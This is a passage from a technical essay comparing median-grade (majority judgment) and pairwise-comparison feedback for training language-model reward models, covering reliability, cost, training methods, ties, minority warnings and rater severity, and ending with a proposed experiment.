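Bansal and colleagues describe this as each method favouring the model trained with it, but only the first row supports that. With 553 prompts, the 0.7-point difference in the second row could easily be chance. The model trained on comparisons may also owe part of its lead to having more training data, about 46,500 judgments against 24,600 for the model trained on grades.

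The result is nevertheless a warning to anyone who tests majority judgment as a source of reward. The model trained on comparisons looks about twice as useful as the other model when outputs are compared, but only equally useful when they are graded. If an experiment used only one of these measures, the choice of measure could determine the result.

The bias isn't inevitable, though. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the model trained on grades slightly beat the plain Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench, even though RewardBench tests only pairwise order, which should suit a model trained on comparisons.

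The best model there learned from grades first and then from comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev tried the simpler approach of putting both kinds of verdict on one scale and treating them as four opinions about the same pair, but agreement did not improve. If a developer has both kinds of data, it seems better to use each separately in training than to merge them into a single label.

### How long the scale should be

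Balinski and Laraki recommend five to seven grades, and Kemm's example suggests that an even shorter scale might suit small panels. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the length of a scale affects agreement. Twelve graduate students scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks and included chatbot answers, summaries and possibly toxic statements.

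The study measures reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from raters' severity and from errors. If R is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Li and colleagues report the figure for all twelve students. Working backwards with the formula gives the figures for one rater and for a panel of three:

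| Scale | Twelve raters | One rater | Three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The shortest scale was narrowly the best, and it is hard to see why the middle one did worst. The drop on the 0–10 scale looks like noise because there were so few raters. It came almost entirely from the six men, whose reliability as a group fell from 0.904 to 0.836, while the six women's barely changed.

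The study also provides little evidence about word grades, because students could give fractions on every scale. A student could score an item 3.7 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale had far more than six possible grades. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judging language outputs agreed more on fine scales than on coarse ones. That counts against cutting the scale to three grades just to avoid the no-show paradox.

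The pooled figures also overstate the reliability to expect from reward data. Raters easily give a toxic statement and a harmless one different scores, and such cases raise the reliability of the whole set. For the 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, the twelve students' combined ratings on the 0–5 scale had a reliability of 0.899. That implies a reliability of about 0.43 for one rater and 0.69 for three.

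The scale made more difference for AI judges, which developers increasingly use in place of human raters. The average score of six AI judges agreed best with the students' average on the 0–5 scale, at 0.853, and worst on the 0–10 scale, at 0.805. On MT-Bench, however, agreement on the 0–5 scale was only 0.517.

AI judges don't consistently do better at comparing, either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between scoring and comparing. Many of the models gave every reply the same score, which turned all the pairs into ties. But when a model did vary its scores, they could be more informative than its comparisons. On one measure of quality, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement (kappa) was 0.353 when scoring and 0.245 when comparing.

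### Close pairs

Grades and comparisons mostly rank items the same way when the differences are large, especially after many judgments. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores on one dataset had a rank correlation of 0.85 with Bradley-Terry scores fitted to people's comparisons.

Bansal and colleagues found that when grades and comparisons conflicted on a pair, the two responses were closer in quality, judging by the grades, than when the methods agreed. Grades also produced more ties, at 41% of pairs against 31% for comparisons. Workers had graded about 80% of the responses above 4 out of 7, so the two responses in a pair often received the same high grade.

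Comparisons therefore give a developer more verdicts on close pairs, but it is unclear how many of these verdicts are right. When the lawyers compared excellent answers with good ones, they preferred the excellent answer 64% of the time, and this fell to 45% when the good answer was longer. If two outputs are nearly equal, a small preference for length can decide the result.

This matters because the outputs sampled from one policy are often similar. A developer who needs to rank them could use grades to separate the good from the bad, then ask for comparisons only among outputs with the same grade. The comparisons would need an "equal" option, and the developer should balance the outputs' lengths where possible. Nobody seems to have tested this combination against either method alone at the same cost.

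### How good an output is

Only grades measure how good an output is, so comparisons can't measure it more reliably. Grades only need to be reliable enough to be worth collecting.

A single grade is imprecise. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two students grading the same response on a five-point scale gave the same grade 36% of the time, grades one step apart another 36% of the time, and grades three or four steps apart about 10% of the time. The crowd workers in Bansal and colleagues' study agreed about as closely. On a seven-point scale, one worker's grade differed from the rounded average of three others' by 1.08 points on average.

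That is usually enough to tell an excellent answer from a useless one, but not a Good answer from a Fair one. If several people grade each output, a developer could use grades of this quality to get a system to decline when its best answer is poor. A single grade per answer would not be enough to rank eight similar answers.

All these figures also describe separate grades or averages. Yang and colleagues averaged their checklist scores, Wang and colleagues averaged their raters' verdicts, and Li and colleagues averaged grades, as did Dsouza and Kovatchev, and none of them used a median.

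The median of a few honest grades is usually less precise than their average. If raters' errors follow a normal distribution, the median of five scores is more precise than the average of three but less precise than the average of four. The median does better than the average when some raters are careless or dishonest. The published figures therefore probably overstate the reliability of majority grades from a careful panel and may understate it for a careless one.

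### What each judgment costs

The lawyers compared two answers in less than half the time they needed to score one. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer. Lawyers who spent longer than the median matched the intended order in 71% of comparisons, while the faster ones matched it in 65%.

Neither Dsouza and Kovatchev nor Bansal and colleagues report how long people took to give an overall grade and to make a comparison. Without such timings, the best guide is the amount of reading. Suppose a developer has five outputs for one prompt:

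| Method | Judgments | Outputs read, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Grade every output | 5 | 5 |
| Compare just enough pairs to link them all | 4 | 8 |
| Compare every pair | 10 | 20 |

A rater who remembers the outputs can reread less, but that is less likely with long answers or when different people judge different pairs. An AI judge has to process everything each time. Bansal and colleagues spent $150 having GPT-3.5-Turbo grade their training responses and $600 having it compare them in pairs, partly because they ran each comparison in both orders to cancel out any preference for the response shown first.

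Comparisons are cheap when a developer wants one verdict on two outputs, and grades are cheaper when there are many outputs per prompt. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that stating an amount takes little longer than choosing, so asking for more detail in a comparison needn't change this much. Grades save money only if raters share a standard. If the developer has to buy three grades to learn as much about how the outputs rank as one comparison would show, most of the saving disappears.

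## What reward a model learns from median grades

A developer still has to turn the grades into a reward. Majority judgment ranks a given set of graded outputs, but a reward model has to give a number to any output, including ones nobody has graded.

Nobody appears to have trained a reward model on majority grades. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) comes closest. It fits a separate reward to each labeler's comparisons and takes the median of the fitted parameters, which limits what a labeler can gain by misreporting, but it doesn't use grades. A developer could use grades in at least four ways, which lead to different rewards.

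### Regressing on each output's median

The simplest way to train the reward model is to find each output's majority grade, code it as a number and minimize squared error. The model gives similar scores to similar outputs, and the mean minimizes squared error, so the model learns the average of similar outputs' majority grades.

Take the earlier case in which 55% of raters would grade an output Good (2) and 45% would grade it Poor (0). The majority grade should be Good, and the mean is 1.10. If the training data contain many outputs like this one, the learned reward depends on how many grades each of them received:

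| Grades per output | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.69 |

With one grade per output, the median is that grade, so this method is equivalent to ordinary averaging. With panels of three or five, it is still close to averaging. A panel of four lowers the reward, because an output gets Poor when the raters split evenly between Poor and a higher grade. If a developer sends some outputs to a fourth rater, the model may learn to penalise whatever those outputs have in common.

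When a model is trained on median grades, an output with one grade counts as much as an output with fifty, unless the developer adds weights. The alternative is to train on every grade separately. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tries both one aggregated label per example and a separate example for each annotator's label, but its regression models use squared error in both cases.

### Fitting individual grades with absolute error

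If the developer trains on individual grades and replaces the squared error (r − g)² with the absolute error |r − g|, the reward that minimizes the average error is a median of the grades. In the example, raising the reward slightly moves it closer to 55% of the grades and further from the other 45%, so training raises it to 2. This works even with one grade per output, provided there are enough similar outputs.

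When grades split evenly, as in Good, Good, Poor and Poor, every reward from 0 to 2 has the same total error, so training could stop anywhere in that range. The developer can restore the rule of taking the lower middle grade by penalizing a reward that is too high slightly more (0.51 per point) than one that is too low (0.49). This picks the right grade for any group of fewer than 50 grades.

Unequal numbers of grades matter less here than in the first method because odd and even panels no longer produce different targets. An output with twenty grades has twenty times the influence of an output with one, but the developer can equalize their influence by dividing by each output's number of grades.

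The serious weakness is that the model takes the median over outputs as well as over raters. Suppose it can't distinguish right answers to hard questions from wrong ones, and 60% of the answers are right. Raters all agree, grading the right answers Excellent and the wrong ones Poor. Absolute error gives every answer the reward for Excellent, because most of the grades are Excellent. Squared error would give every answer 1.8, which at least reflects the risk that it is wrong. With a median reward, a confident guess would get the same reward as a correct answer whenever such guesses are right more than half the time.

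### Predicting the whole distribution of grades

The thresholds that Afsharrad and colleagues learn for comparisons come from a standard model for grades of single items. Each output has a score s, and

P(grade is k or lower) = σ(threshold above k − s)

The median grade is then the one whose interval contains the output's score s. If the thresholds are −2, 0 and 2 and s is 0.5, the model predicts a 38% chance of a grade of Fair or lower and an 82% chance of Good or lower, so the median is Good.

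However, the choice between the median and the mean hardly matters under this model. A higher score shifts the whole distribution of grades upwards, so for any two outputs, the predicted grades of one always dominate those of the other. Every rule that respects domination therefore gives the same order, apart from ties. The model also cannot represent both an output that half the raters find Excellent and half find Poor, and an output that everybody finds Good.

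A more flexible version predicts each threshold separately. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) replaces a scale of K grades with K − 1 yes-or-no questions about whether the grade is above a given level. On our scale there are three, and a single Good answers all of them (above Poor, above Fair, not above Good). Suppose the model predicts these chances for a new output:

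| Above Poor | Above Fair | Above Good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | 30% |

Suppose the model predicts that 30% of raters would grade an output above Good, 35% would grade it Good, and 35% would grade it below Good. The median is Good, because at least half the raters would grade it Good or higher and fewer than half would grade it higher. More raters would grade it below Good than above, so the output is Good−. The developer can therefore apply the tie-break of majority judgment to outputs that nobody has graded.

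This method works with one grade per output and with panels that have an even number of raters. Its predictions still combine disagreement between raters with the model's own uncertainty, but they show the full spread of grades. For the hard questions above, it would predict 60% Excellent and 40% Poor, and a developer could decide that 40% Poor is too high. It can also include a term for each rater's severity, if the raters have graded enough of the same outputs. It seems clearly the best of the four methods, though the developer must make sure that the predicted chances never rise from one threshold to the next.

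### Turning the ranking into pairs

The fourth way keeps the usual training procedure. The developer ranks the outputs for each prompt by majority judgment, lists every pair in the ranking and fits a Bradley-Terry model to those pairs. Eight outputs yield up to 28 pairs without anyone comparing outputs directly.

With one grade per output, the ranking is the order of the grades. Outputs with the same grade tie and produce no pair, and an output graded by a lenient rater tends to beat one graded by a strict rater. With three to five grades per output, the tie-break settles many pairs, and a win by one grade in the tie-break counts as much as a win with a median of Excellent against Poor. If some outputs have more grades than others, an output whose only grade is Excellent can win every pair it is in.

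The gaps between the rewards are also hard to interpret, because the same difference in quality can produce different gaps. When separate random panels of strict and lenient raters graded outputs A and B in the earlier example, the worse output came first a quarter of the time. Many such pairs would produce a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the same panel graded both outputs, A would always come first and the gap would grow until regularisation stopped it. Since training uses only pairs, the model also no longer learns whether the best output is any good.

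Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, made pairs from grades in a safer order. Each participant graded six statements on a seven-point scale, and the researchers paired statements within each participant's grades, so each participant's severity cancelled out. Dropping pairs that differed by one point or less improved the reward model even on a test set that excluded only exact ties, which suggests that one-point differences are a noisy training signal. The researchers also had to stop training before one full pass through the pairs, which they attribute to the many pairs that shared a statement. Twenty-eight pairs from eight outputs contain much less information than 28 separate comparisons.

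Comparing outputs only within each rater's grades is a sensible way to handle differences in severity between raters, but the result isn't majority judgment. The Bradley-Terry fit, rather than a median, combines the raters' judgments, much as it would if they had compared the outputs directly.

### The same grades, different spacing

Suppose the developer learns every output's majority grade perfectly. The reward still needs numbers, and the order of the words leaves a lot of freedom in choosing them. Compare a policy that always gives a Good output with one that gives an Excellent or a Fair output at even odds:

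| Coding of Poor, Fair, Good, Excellent | Always Good | Excellent or Fair |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 4, 5, 5.5 | 5 | 4.75 |

Both codings respect the order of the grades, and the raters' grades can't determine which coding is right. Training on expected reward favours the gamble under the first coding and the safe policy under the second. For example, if a joke either delights people or falls flat, the coding determines whether the policy learns to try it.

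This problem affects penalised training, which, with τ set to 1, favours Excellent over Good by a factor of 20 under the first coding and 1.6 under the second. Best-of-n selection avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the finished outputs.

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs per prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes the effect of the scale's size but not of the spacing between grades. If a group contains one Fair, two Goods and one Excellent, the Good outputs get a standardised reward of −0.33 under the first coding, which makes them less likely, and +0.23 under the second, which makes them more likely.

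Developers can also train on ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that an output's quantile among the original policy's outputs stays the same under any recoding that preserves order. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) instead use ranks within the group, giving the best output 2, the worst −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. On a summarisation task with an 8-billion-parameter model, their method reached GRPO's final reward on the validation set after only 100 steps, and the policy at that point won 52% of comparisons with GRPO's final one. They also calculate that, with eight outputs per prompt, the squared size of the method's updates is about 1.7 times that of GRPO's, so some of the gain in speed may come from larger updates.

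Ranks suit majority judgment, but grades produce ties. Tied outputs must share a rank, because if all eight outputs are Good, giving them different ranks would reward some and punish others for no reason. Spacing ranks evenly is also a way of coding grades as numbers. In a group with equal numbers of outputs from the safe policy and the gamble, both would average zero, so training would favor neither. That may be the most faithful way to treat purely ordinal grades, but it is wrong if the people using the system prefer one policy to the other.

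*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) avoids both codings and ranks by splitting a ten-point score from an AI judge into a series of questions about whether the output scored at least 1, at least 2 and so on. It standardises the answers to each question within the group and adds them up. With the same policy model and a GRPO-style formula, its best weighting of the questions raised the average over three benchmarks from 0.469 to 0.481. The gain is small, but it shows that training doesn't need to treat grades as amounts.

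### Flat regions

Medians also produce many ties. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on crowdsourced fact-checking, gives an example that can be adapted to our scale. An output with four Poors and six Fairs has the same median as one with six Fairs and four Excellents, although the second is obviously better. The work calls the median the orthodox summary of ordered categories but finds the mean more useful in many practical cases.

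The average of five grades from 0 (Poor) to 3 (Excellent) can take sixteen values, but their median can take only four. Suppose two outputs are equally good, and raters would grade each of them Poor 10% of the time, Fair 20%, Good 50% and Excellent 20%. The outputs tie 34% of the time if each gets a single grade, and 63% of the time if each gets the median of five. With more raters, the medians become more reliable but also tie more often.

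Inside such a flat region, an output that 51% of raters grade at least Good gets the same reward as one that 95% grade that highly, so training does not respond to improvement or decline until the median changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed that scores that are too close together slow training even when they are in the right order.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured the cost of a median directly, although with AI judges. A language model that grades an output from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each grade. They summarised these probabilities in several ways and checked which of two outputs came out ahead on RewardBench:

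| Summary of the judge's grades | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, lowered when bad grades are likely | 88.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Mean, rounded to a whole grade | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Median | 84.6% | 73.6% |

The median does worse than the mean, but rounding the mean removes most of its advantage. So the main problem is that whole grades are coarse, not that the median ignores extreme grades. The median tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o, and the mean was right on 70% of those, counting ties as half right. But these probabilities describe one judge's uncertainty, and a panel of people may disagree for better reasons.

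Ties are even more damaging when a developer selects among several outputs. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The model used only about twenty different scores, and 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the highest-scored answer captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. On a separate set of pairs, asking the same model to compare the answers cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made them easy for both methods.

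Finer grades can help training even when they aren't more accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions with AI judges that checked each answer against a list of criteria. One version of the judge answered true or false for each criterion, and the other gave a score from 0 to 10. The scores reduced the share of tied outputs in all eight settings and led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, scores led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made its verdicts less accurate. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

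A developer who trains on the median alone gets the coarseness of majority judgment without the tie-break that would separate most of these outputs.

### Warnings from a minority

A median ignores a fault until half the raters notice it. Suppose raters who notice a dangerous error grade an output Poor and everyone else grades it Excellent:

| Share who notice | Reward from the median | Reward from the mean |
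|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2.70 |
| 40% | 3 | 1.80 |
| 49% | 3 | 1.53 |
| 51% | 0 | 1.47 |

In the earlier case of five raters and a dangerous output, this put one output in the wrong place in a ranking. It does more damage in a reward. Training makes every similar output more likely, so a policy could learn to make the errors that most raters miss.

The jump in the last row isn't rare if raters mostly use the ends of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask research questions, over 85% of ratings on a five-point scale were either 1 or 5. With three such ratings, one rater can move the median from the bottom of the scale to the top.

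Some researchers consider it an advantage that the median ignores a lone dissenter. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by AI systems, takes the median of three AI judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't determine the score. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the result is 1 instead of 0.67. Averaging would make the most difference on the two criteria that require the most professional judgment, where it would move more than half of the scores by over 0.05. But a dissenting judge is also most likely to have noticed something the others missed on those two criteria.

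Averaging can lose warnings too. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) trains a judge of AI-generated video on mean human scores, but it gives less weight to examples with high disagreement or omits them, which may keep many warnings out of the average.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Bradley-Terry rewards, which are learned from pairwise comparisons, can smooth away rare but important preferences, while *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* says that they favour outputs to which no group strongly objects. Both can be right, depending on which outputs raters compare. Suppose 60% of raters rank a dangerous output first and 40% rank it last. Against a single safe output, it wins by 60 to 40. If raters compare ten outputs, the dangerous one still wins 60% of its comparisons, but a safe output that the majority ranks second and the minority ranks first wins 93%.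 The extra comparisons show how low the minority ranks the dangerous output.

If the reward model predicts the whole distribution of grades, the developer can use a stricter standard than the median, such as the highest grade that at least 80% of raters would give or exceed. The dangerous output would then count as Poor once more than 20% of raters noticed the error. But the same share of raters could also lower an output's grade merely because they disliked its style. Asking raters to flag dangerous errors separately seems better, because it keeps warnings apart from matters of taste.

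### Severity learned as quality

When a strict panel grades one output and a lenient panel grades another, the grades can rank the two in the wrong order. A reward model can make such an error matter less or more, depending on how the developer assigned outputs to panels.

If raters are assigned to outputs at random, training helps because a reward model pools the grades of similar outputs, in effect giving each kind of output a very large panel. Suppose 60% of raters are lenient and all raters grade as in the earlier severity example. With separate panels of three, majority judgment orders the two outputs wrongly 23% of the time. A model trained with absolute error on thousands of outputs like these would learn Excellent for the better kind and Good for the worse, even with one grade per output. Unusual outputs wouldn't benefit, because few others resemble them.

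If outputs aren't assigned to raters at random, the reward model attributes differences in rater severity to the outputs themselves. Suppose the developer sends long answers to its most experienced raters, who are also the strictest. The model then learns that long answers are worse, and the policy learns to be brief. More data collected the same way only makes the model more certain of this error. Having the same panel grade all the outputs for a prompt would reduce the problem.

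The median is also sensitive to small changes in the balance between two large groups of raters, although a few extreme raters have little effect on it. In the severity example, lenient raters grade the better output Excellent and strict ones grade it Fair. If the share of lenient raters falls from 55% to 45% between two rounds of data collection, the output's median drops by two grades, while its mean falls only from 2.1 to 1.9.

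### Evidence from consensus statements and AI judges

Among published work, Bakker and colleagues' study of consensus statements comes closest to testing medians of human grades on AI outputs. British participants in small groups wrote their opinions on political questions, and a 70-billion-parameter language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each of 16 drafts, and the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The participants then graded the chosen statements.

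The system beat versions without the reward model, whether the researchers compared the groups' mean or median grades. Medians and means can therefore lead to the same conclusion when people evaluate a finished system, but this result doesn't show what would happen if the system used medians to choose the drafts. The researchers did try choosing drafts by the least satisfied member's predicted agreement, or by the product of all members' predicted agreement, and found no reliable difference in the participants' grades. The choice of rule may matter little when every draft aims at consensus, so a test with outputs that divide people would be more informative.

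Their design suggests a way to handle missing grades. Because the reward model predicts each person's agreement from that person's written opinion, a developer could predict grades for everyone, including people who never saw the output, and then take the median. The existing model isn't suitable for this because it was trained on pairwise comparisons and its scores for different people have no common zero, but a version trained on the grades themselves would be suitable.

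Combining the judgments of several AI judges may not always help. *EvoLM* (2026) tested five ways of combining five small judges, including averaging and majority vote. All five produced worse policies than a single judge did, scoring 66.2% to 67.7% against 69.3%. The comparison probably favoured the single judge, because the same model also evaluated the results. Instead of a plain average, *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out cases on which the judges disagree.

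Plain averaging may not be the best way to combine people's feedback. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) finds that more elaborate methods do better when the feedback has five or more levels, yet the usual training procedures reduce such feedback to two or three levels and then average it. None of this work tests majority judgment, but it suggests that a median-based reward should be compared with these methods as well as with the mean.

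### A decisive experiment

A developer could begin with existing data. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 grades on a five-point scale for each of 750 outputs, 15 for each of 50 open-ended prompts, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of outputs for the same prompts. The developer could randomly hide all but three grades per output, then check how often the median of those three puts outputs in the same order as the median of all 25, and do the same for the mean. The researchers used only averages. They found that existing reward models agree less with people on outputs that divide raters, where the mean and the median are most likely to differ.

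Fifty prompts are too few to train a good reward model, so a full test needs new data. It would have to meet four conditions:

1. The same raters both grade and compare, on different prompts and in random order, so that differences between people don't look like differences between methods.
2. Each method gets the same amount of paid time rather than the same number of judgments.
3. A computer decides at random which outputs each rater sees. For half the prompts one panel judges all the outputs, and for the other half each output has its own panel.
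4. For a held-out set of prompts, every rater judges everything.

The last condition takes the most work. With 100 prompts, five outputs each and 25 raters, it requires 12,500 grades and 25,000 comparisons, in total 20% more than the 31,250 judgments that Jiang and colleagues collected. It is essential because only complete judgments can show how much the missing ones distorted each reward.

The researchers would then train reward models from the same starting point on each kind of data. The graded data would support all four median methods and a plain average. The comparison data would include one set with forced choices and one that allows "equal" and "both bad". The researchers should first check each model's ranking against the one that the complete judgments produce under the same rule, so that they don't count a difference in values as an error.

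Next, each reward model would select among new outputs and train a policy. New raters would both grade and compare the results, since a reward can look better when people judge it by the method that produced it. A 90% chance of detecting a win rate of 55% at the 5% significance level requires about 1,050 independent comparisons. Some outputs should contain expert-confirmed errors that only a minority of ordinary raters notice, to measure how many of those raters' warnings each method loses.

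Majority judgment would fail by its own standard if the models trained on grades matched the complete majority-judgment order no better than a model trained on comparisons collected in the same time. A developer would have good reason to switch to majority judgment if the models trained on grades matched that order clearly better, lost few warnings, and did about as well when new raters compared the results.
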